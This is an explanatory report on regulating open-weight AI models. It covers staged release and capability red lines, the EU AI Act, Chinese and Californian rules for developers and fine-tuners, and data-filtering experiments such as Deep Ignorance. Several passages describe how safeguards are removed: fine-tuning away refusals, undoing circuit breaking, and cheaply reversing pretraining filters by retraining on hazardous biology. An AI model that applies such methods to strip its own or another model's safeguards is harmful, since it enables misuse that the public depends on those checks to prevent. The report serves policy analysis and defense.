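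The other 36 families were not necessarily dangerous, since many may have been too weak to pose much risk, but a law requiring such evidence would have held up nearly all of them unless it exempted weaker models. Tse and colleagues would scale the testing to the model's capability. They propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed models, standard protocols for one that matches them, and simplified tests for one well below them.

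Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, proposes a more gradual route in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company says it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A release might begin with API access for a small group, then widen to monitored public access, and eventually reach open weights. Early access lets defenders patch their systems, and monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model before open release removes the controls.

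The company would add hosted fine-tuning as a stage between the API and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The idea is still useful because it gives businesses much of the customisation they want from open weights. It would not satisfy people who need to keep data on their own machines or who don't want any company to be able to cut them off.

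To decide whether to publish Inkling's weights, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It considered this evidence sufficient to conclude that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company says that being less dangerous than the most dangerous models is not enough by itself, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its conclusion depends on a comparison with models that people can already download, and each release raises that baseline.

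Tse and colleagues don't resolve this problem either. Their red lines are absolute, but they also say that a model adds minimal risk if it replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They don't say which takes priority when a model crosses a red line that other open models have already crossed. As the frontier advances, a model could also be far enough behind it to qualify for simplified tests and still be more dangerous than any model of 2026.

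In his July 2026 statement, Amodei called for the law to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He would use the tests to determine whether a particular open model poses extra risk and whether its developer can reduce it. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models".

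Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous because Amodei praises open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Amodei's proposal could therefore be a disclosure rule or a licence for the most capable models. A licence seems more likely, since he stresses that nobody can withdraw weights after release, but he has not committed to one.

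### Whether such conditions amount to a ban

Masnick thinks that Amodei's conditions would have much of the effect of a ban. He mainly objects to the proposed crackdown on distillation, a technique he sees as a way for developers of cheaper models to catch up. If tests can detect dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, he argues, action against distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects companies like Anthropic from competition. He accepts that safety testing is important but warns that a legal requirement can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes a similar charge of regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

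Masnick is right about distillation as far as misuse is concerned. Amodei wants the crackdown on distillation mainly because he worries about authoritarian governments. A government that cares only about misuse could adopt the testing requirement without restricting distillation.

A testing requirement is easier to defend than a ban on a category of models because it stops only models that fail, and an exemption for weaker models would protect most small developers. Thinking Machines, a much younger company than Google or OpenAI, managed internal tests, outside tests and adversarial fine-tuning for its first open model, Inkling. But it is hardly a typical small developer, since a company that can train a model with 975 billion parameters can probably afford to test it. The exemption will cover fewer developers over time if the capability threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper.

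Masnick's objection is strongest where the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same. Security teams and attackers can both use a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, so a strict cyber threshold would withhold some of the models that programmers most want. Biology may be easier, because much dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents that a developer can leave out of the training data. If that works, a model could pass a biological test without being much worse at anything else.

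Conditions on release could amount to a ban for the best coding models, though not for models in general. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm those models would do and how long the restriction lasts.

### One model in three zones

A hypothetical new model is very good at writing and attacking software. Evaluators give it 100 hacking tasks on simulated company networks. The regulator has set the yellow line at 60 completed tasks and the red line at 80 for hosted services, and at 45 and 65 for open weights. All the numbers are invented.

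| Situation | Tasks completed | Yellow and red lines | Zone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with refusals and filters working | 20 | 60 and 80 | Green | The public can use the service |
| Weights proposed for publication, refusals removed by evaluators | 55 | 45 and 65 | Yellow | Vetted defenders get access first |
| Same weights, after defenders have fixed many flaws | 55 | 60 and 70 | Green | The developer publishes |
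| Before publication, evaluators also add better agent software | 72 | 45 and 65 | Red | The developer suspends the release |
| That agent software appears only after publication | 72 | 60 and 70 | Red | Copies stay in circulation |

The result in the second row depends on how far the regulator lowers the lines. A score of 55 would be green under the lines for hosted services. Tse and colleagues give good reasons for a lower line. But the evaluators have already removed the refusals, so the regulator shouldn't also lower the line to account for their absence, because that would count the same weakness twice.

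In the third row, the model is the same and society is better prepared. This is the main attraction of a staged release, but someone has to decide when society is prepared enough. Thinking Machines lists how to measure readiness among the questions it has not answered.

The last two rows differ only in when someone thought of the better agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after any material change in tools or agent capabilities, but once a model's weights are published, outsiders make most of those changes.

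Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. When an open model appears, a closed model with similar capabilities has therefore probably been on sale for some months, which gives defenders a head start. The programmer antirez makes this point in a reply to Amodei, and argues that the real danger is a leak of an untested model from a closed laboratory. The risk of leaks is a good reason to guard closed weights, but it doesn't make a planned release any safer.

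Other developers may also catch up during a long yellow stage. If a foreign competitor publishes an equally capable model after two months, the original model would be green under a marginal-risk test but still yellow under the fixed lines.

### Who sets the line, who checks and who must obey

Nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement about a model's zone. Tse and colleagues expect actors with different tolerances for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. For example, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after completing its own evaluations, and Anthropic later warned about the model. Anthropic objected largely because anyone can download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Özcan and colleagues describe the general problem that one company can freely publish a model another would consider too dangerous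 to release.

A threshold also needs a rule for unclear results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers might never publish a highly capable model if they had to prove safety beyond doubt, but many uncertain cases would go through if regulators had to prove danger.

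Zhang proposes describing the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is of little use to a lone novice with a weekend may be very useful to a trained team with a year. Unless evaluators specify the attacker, two of them can report opposite results about the same model and both be right. Such descriptions would make the threat-source part of the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework more precise, though someone would still have to choose which attackers to consider.

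Outside checking is equally unsettled. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, the evaluation organisation METR and other reviewers commented on its worst-case tests. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and explained why it rejected the rest. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent recommendations, so the review probably improved the tests. But OpenAI decided which advice to follow, and METR had no power to delay the release.

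Other developers disclose less. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found Thinking Machines' model card much shorter than he expects from an American laboratory. He also found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on its training data, which is awkward for a company that hopes to make open models safer partly by choosing their training data. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to a model's weights and internal states. These would let outsiders check much more than a model card does, but developers can decline them.

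Chinese developers have begun to set their own conditions for release. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax has kept some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. However, these are company policies, which the companies can change when a competitor gets ahead.

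Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Zhang finds that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for using it. A developer that disagrees with a red classification can therefore publish anyway, unless the law where it operates forbids it.

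## What current laws require at each stage, and how they treat open weights

None of the laws described below requires developers to get a licence before publishing weights. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model and fine the developer if it refuses. China mainly regulates services offered to the public, and American states mainly require disclosure. The text of these laws establishes who has which duties, but it isn't evidence that companies comply or that compliance prevents harm.

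### What the EU requires of original developers

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained weights, and a system adds the parts that let people use it, such as an interface. Hacker and Holweg (2025) explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to the "provider" of the model, usually the original developer. Separate rules apply to the providers of systems and to deployers.

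Publishing weights for download in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing a model on the EU market, even if the download is free. The European Commission confirms that the rules apply wherever the developer is based. A Chinese or American company that publishes weights therefore has duties in the EU even if it runs no service there. A university or hobbyist may have no such duties, because their release may not be part of a commercial activity.

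The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties:

- They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
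- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, but only if they also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, Article 54(6) also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it. This saves them money, but the authorities may have no local contact for a foreign developer that only offers its model in Europe as a download.

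A model can be open-weight without qualifying for the open-source exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* lists licence terms that disqualify a model from the exemption, including limits to research or non-commercial use and a requirement for large companies to get a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have included a separate-licence requirement, set at 700 million monthly users, so Meta would have to meet all four duties even though anyone can download the weights.

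The training-data summary is the only one of the four duties that deals directly with what a model learns, and it requires developers to disclose information about their data but not to remove any of it. The template requires developers to list the web domains that supplied the most data and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. Published papers on how viruses spread are legal, so a developer can train on thousands of them and still comply. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, including Llama 3 and the original DeepSeek R1.

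### When an open model loses its exemptions

The exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual calculations. The official reasoning, given on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, is that openness alone is not enough to exempt such a model from the rules.

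A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic on other grounds, such as test results or number of users, but people may have downloaded the weights before it does.

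Hacker and Holweg also point out that if "most advanced" means the best few models at any given time, a model would drop out of the category when newer ones overtook it, even though its risks had not changed. They argue for a fixed standard instead. Their argument is especially strong for open weights, because an old open model stays in circulation after its developer has stopped maintaining it.

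*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Hacker and Holweg list the other main duties as assessing and reducing systemic risks, red teaming (simulated attacks), cybersecurity and incident reporting. A developer can evaluate and red-team a model before publishing it, and open weights don't make this harder. Incident reporting is harder with open weights because the developer will hear only about incidents that somebody chooses to report.

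Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

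The Code includes something close to the staged release that Tse and colleagues recommend. Signatories commit to keeping a model off the market, restricting it, or withdrawing it where necessary to keep systemic risk acceptable. The Code's examples of safety measures include giving vetted users access first and initially holding back the weights from public download. So the most developed lifecycle law already includes a decision on release. The developer makes that decision, as under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, but here a regulator can question it.

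According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission also expects developers to notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which could give the AI Office time to object before publication. After publication, a recall order could make a developer delete its own download page and might persuade repositories to do the same, but existing copies would still work.

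### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model could in principle become the provider of a new one. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as summarised in its *General FAQ*, treat modifiers as providers only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, modifiers need only meet the duties for their own changes, for example by documenting the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

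By the formula above, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. To cross it, a modifier would have to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

Developers of open models do not always disclose how much compute they used. When they don't, the compute threshold for a modifier is a third of a fixed figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a model with systemic risk, the figure is 10^25 FLOPs, so the modifier has to use more than 3.3 × 10^24, about as much as DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3. For other models, the figure is 10^23, so the threshold is 3.3 × 10^22.

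The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the compute threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The high threshold spares thousands of small firms paperwork over harmless changes, as intended. But the amount of compute used indicates little about how dangerous a modification is. Gomes objects that removing safeguards takes too little compute to trigger any duties, while a laboratory that spends months making a model safer might cross the threshold. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds that the treatment of fine-tuning and open-source models may create loopholes for companies that want to avoid regulation.

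*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives another reason to doubt compute as a measure. It cites research on techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning and better agent software. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So a modifier can add a good deal of capability, as well as remove safeguards, without becoming a provider.

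### Services, deployers and liability in the EU

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's open model becomes the provider of an AI system, whether or not it fine-tunes the model. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that users are told they are dealing with an AI, and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These rules have applied since August 2026, and the exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover them.

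The Act will impose much heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. It also gave providers of existing systems four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. It left the duties on general-purpose models and the open-source exemptions largely unchanged.

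Once the high-risk duties apply, one of them will fit open weights badly. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must set out in a written agreement what information and technical help the supplier will give. The law exempts open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. A developer whose weights anyone can download may not know which companies have put them into a recruitment tool, so it is hard to see how it would sign agreements with them.

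The Omnibus also divides supervision according to who made the model. The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If an unrelated company builds on an open model, a national authority normally supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. The two regulators may therefore have to determine together whether a fault came from the base model or from the company that adapted it.

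People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties under the Act. This is sensible for harmless uses, such as running a model at home to summarise recipes, but it also leaves private misuse to criminal law, apart from a new prohibition in the Act that covers abusive images.

Liability rules apply after somebody has suffered harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume defectiveness or causation in technically complex cases. According to Hacker and Holweg, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Other harms fall under national law, where victims of discrimination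 don't have to prove fault but people harmed by defamation, for example, usually do. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, also becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same thing here as in the AI Act, so that a new provider is always a new manufacturer. Combined with the Commission's threshold, this could work against victims, because almost no fine-tuner would then count as a manufacturer on this ground. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name would still be liable as its manufacturer, so the change would benefit modifiers who only publish weights.

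The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for defects, not the volunteer who wrote the software. Courts will have to decide whether a large company is engaged in a commercial activity when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service. The answer matters because such companies publish most of the capable open models.

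### China's rules on public services

Chinese law matters especially for open weights because most of the largest open models come from China. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 27 organisations that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. Fifteen are based in China and four in the United States.

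China's main law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must use training data and base models from lawful sources, prevent illegal output, handle complaints and correct the model when it produces prohibited content. If a service can influence public opinion, a criterion regulators interpret broadly, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

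The Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a provider mentions access through an API but not the publication of weights. On the most natural reading, a developer that only uploads weights to ModelScope has no duties under the Measures, though it would have duties in the EU if it acted commercially.

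In practice, the exclusion matters less for the big developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI also run public chatbots, so they must meet the rules for those services and have good reason to train their models to comply. But the assessment covers the service, including its filters, and the service may behave differently from the downloaded weights. A research institute with no chatbot could publish a powerful model without any assessment under the Measures.

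A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the technical details and has applied since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but regulators can use it when they assess a service. Developers should check a sample from each data source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The finished model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought not to answer.

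This goes further than the EU's training-data summary, since developers have to remove material as well as describe it. However, the standard's 31 risk categories mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, and none is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. A developer could filter its data as the standard recommends and still leave in the virology that worries biosecurity researchers.

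Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Services must add hidden labels to the file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels as well. Nobody may maliciously remove the labels or supply tools for doing so. The service's software usually adds them, so someone who runs the weights privately can leave that software out, though doing so to deceive people could still be illegal.

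China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. Its second version, from September 2025, treated open models as a distinct source of risk, partly because flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it. A third version followed in September 2026. In practice, the main constraints on Chinese publishers are still their own policies, such as DeepSeek's new release policy, and informal pressure from officials.

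### State laws in the United States

Congress has left most AI regulation to the states, and California has regulated it most extensively. Its training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish a summary of the data used to develop it, including the sources, the rough number of data points and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law has no general exemption for open models, and it applies even if the system is free.

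California's law also treats modifiers very differently from the EU's. A "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes how it works or performs. The law has no compute threshold, so someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens may well have to publish a summary of the data, despite being 500,000 times below the EU's compute threshold. This duty is light, and the summary would not restore missing safeguards.

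California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53, also took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

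Under this law, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching a hosted service. But the law doesn't give anyone the power to block a release because of what the report discloses. A company could in principle disclose a serious risk and publish the weights the next day, as long as it followed its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

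California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also forbids websites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly offering a generative AI system that lacks the labels the law requires for images, video and audio. The ban starts on 1 January 2027. It is one of the few rules anywhere that put a duty on sites like Hugging Face for hosting models, but it does not require them to look for dangerous capabilities.

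The same law shows the limits of a licence as a safety measure. A company whose system has more than a million monthly users must require its licensees to preserve the labelling function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. If the weights are open, the licensee loses legal permission to use the model but can still run it.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, which stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Jernite and colleagues, whose survey runs to May 2026, describe a federal approach that relies on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm has occurred. The voluntary federal review of new models fits that description.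 If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers of open weights would have few AI-specific duties beyond export controls.

### Two proposals for regulating modifiers

Most modifiers fall below the EU's compute threshold, and California's disclosure rule requires little of them. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. Before releasing a modified model, the modifier would assess who could be harmed and how. If the assessment showed a major new risk, the modifier would count as a provider, even if the change took little compute.

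Under their test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would generally not make a firm a provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. Changing the weights to remove refusals nearly always would. Connecting an unmodified model to a company's document archive normally wouldn't, although it might if the archive belonged to a nuclear safety agency. These results match the danger much better than a FLOP count does.

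The test's weakness is that modifiers apply it to themselves. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes in ways nobody intended. A small firm that fills in a template about likely consequences won't find such a problem unless it also tests the model, and a malicious modifier won't fill in the template at all.

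For honest firms, Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance." The original developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier runs the same tests on the modified model, adds others for its particular use, and compares the results. Suppose an insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the base model gives the same discriminatory answers, its developer is responsible. If only the modified version does, the modifier is responsible. If both contributed, both may be liable. For minor changes, Hacker and Holweg would require only an internal analysis and documentation, and they would let small businesses use simplified forms.

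Open weights make abuse harder to see while it is happening, but they can make it easier to establish afterwards which change to a model caused a fault. This requires comparison with an unchanged copy of the base model, and Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit one. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and rerun the tests years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have altered it or switched it off.

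Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more cautious about regulating modifiers directly. They point out that Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others, and that monitoring so many more developers would take more resources. They also found few verified cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, though this may be because the causal link is hard to prove. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers only if harms persist.

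The duties they have in mind for original developers include monitoring how customers use a model, checking customers' identities and blocking risky kinds of fine-tuning. They accept that many of these are impractical for open models. A developer that publishes weights can still test what modifiers could do and leave a safety margin in its assessment. But if that test shows that a cheap modification would make the model unacceptably dangerous, and no safeguard in the weights would withstand it, the only effective measure left is to withhold the weights. A strict duty to prevent dangerous modifications would therefore act as a release restriction for some open models.

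If regulating modifiers does become necessary, Williams and colleagues would first ask whether the original model was already regulated. If it was, a modifier who knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or had other reasons to believe the change could create unacceptable risk, would have to register with an authority. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer or a large jump in ability on high-risk tasks. The modifier would then have to show either that the risk remains acceptable or that new safeguards keep it under control.

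This test would cover a hobbyist who removes a frontier model's refusals and uploads the result. At present the hobbyist has no duties as a model provider in the EU, because the change takes too little compute to trigger them. Registration would also let repositories run a simple check and refuse modified versions of regulated models that have no registration number. It would not help with someone who makes the same change and tells nobody.

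### One small firm, three markets

Suppose a ten-person company in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of conversations about sleep problems. It sells the result as a chatbot to customers in Germany, California and China. The company hasn't noticed that the fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

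In the EU, the firm is the provider of an AI system, so it must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI and mark the output as artificially generated. The compute it used is far below the threshold, so it has no duties under the AI Act's model rules, including any duty to check whether the model's safeguards still work. If the chatbot gives advice that injures someone, the firm may be liable as a manufacturer, which gives it a financial reason to test.

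A model's original developer can shift its EU duties to a much smaller company by excluding EU use in its licence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* considers a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds a system with it and sells that system inside the EU. The original developer is normally the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the system becomes the provider instead. Our Brazilian firm would then need to summarise the training data of a model it didn't train, and the information might not be public. If the model posed systemic risk, the firm would also face the full set of safety duties.

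In California, the firm probably has to publish a summary of its training data, because its fine-tuning changed how the model performs. The firm is much too small for the frontier law to apply. If it offers the chatbot to the public in China, the Interim Measures apply and require content controls, labelling and probably a security assessment. The regulator can have the service blocked if the firm doesn't comply. Of the three jurisdictions, only China would be likely to require a test of refusals before launch, and that test would focus on the content China prohibits.

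If the firm instead drops the chatbot and publishes the fine-tuned weights for free, most of its Chinese duties disappear because it no longer offers a service. In the EU, it no longer runs a system, and it has no model duties below the threshold. California's disclosure rule probably still applies. The firm therefore has the fewest duties when it has the least control over how the model is used, and every later user downloads a model with weakened safeguards. The original developer is no more responsible for the weakened safeguards than before, and may never learn of them.

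Enforcement also depends on the firm wanting to do business in these markets. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has little practical power over a ten-person firm in Brazil with no assets in the EU or California, though it could press app stores, payment companies and repositories to stop dealing with the firm.

| Stage | Main duty | Who has it | Gap for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | EU and California: publish a summary. China: screen data for prohibited content | Original developer; in California also many modifiers; in China the service provider | No duty aimed at removing material on biological or chemical weapons |
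| Training and testing | EU: evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risk. California: publish a safety framework | Developers of the largest models | Compute thresholds can miss capable models trained cheaply |
| Publication of weights | EU: keep systemic risk acceptable. California: publish a report first | Original developer | No prior licence; a recall leaves existing copies working; China's service rules probably don't apply |
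| Hosting | California, from 2027: don't knowingly offer systems without required labels | Model repository | The duty does not concern dangerous capabilities |
| Fine-tuning | EU: document changes above one-third of original compute. California: publish a data summary | Modifier | Someone can remove safeguards far below the EU threshold |
| Public service | EU: disclose and mark AI output. China: assess, filter and label | System provider or deployer | The duties end if the firm publishes weights instead of running a service |
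| Private use | Ordinary criminal law | User | Nobody monitors the model |
| After harm | EU: compensate for injury and some other losses | Manufacturer, including some modifiers | Non-commercial open-source developers are exempt; anonymous modifiers are hard to sue |

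## Experiments on removing dangerous material from training data

None of the laws described above imposes a duty to remove material on biological or chemical weapons from training data, but such a duty would suit open weights better than most lifecycle rules do. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, someone who runs a private copy has no such knowledge to unlock. Experiments since 2025 suggest that filtering makes models worse at a chosen science, but they provide much weaker evidence that this effect lasts when someone deliberately retrains the model.

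### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed public account. The main training set contained about 410 million web documents, far too many to check with a large language model, so the researchers filtered it in two stages.

The first stage is a word search. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on potentially hazardous biology, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It scores each remaining document, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold.

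On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). The classifier prevents many of the harmless documents from being removed, but it also lets a few more hazardous ones through.

Building both stages of the filter and running them on all the data added 0.83% to the compute used for training. Cost is therefore a weak objection to requiring companies to filter training data, at least for a company that can afford pretraining.

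### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their "strong" filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms. Their "weak" filter applied the same rule for most of the training but used a classifier in the final stage, which covered 50 billion tokens and included more scientific text. They added data to replace what the filters removed, so that every model trained on the same amount.

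The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. They first discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

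| Model | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder version | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing on the harder version. On multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so they still had some relevant knowledge or could rule out some wrong answers. Their general ability hardly changed.

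The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous topics. The two did about equally well against ordinary prompts, but filtering held up much better when the models were fine-tuned on hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models whose only safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering therefore looks like a good way to prevent well-meaning modifiers from accidentally removing a model's safeguards.

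Filtering is a weaker defense against deliberate attack. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of what the model originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker has suitable texts and can fine-tune a model. The main obstacle for a novice would be knowing which of many thousands of papers to collect. A trained team could overcome this and then publish the retrained model for everyone else.

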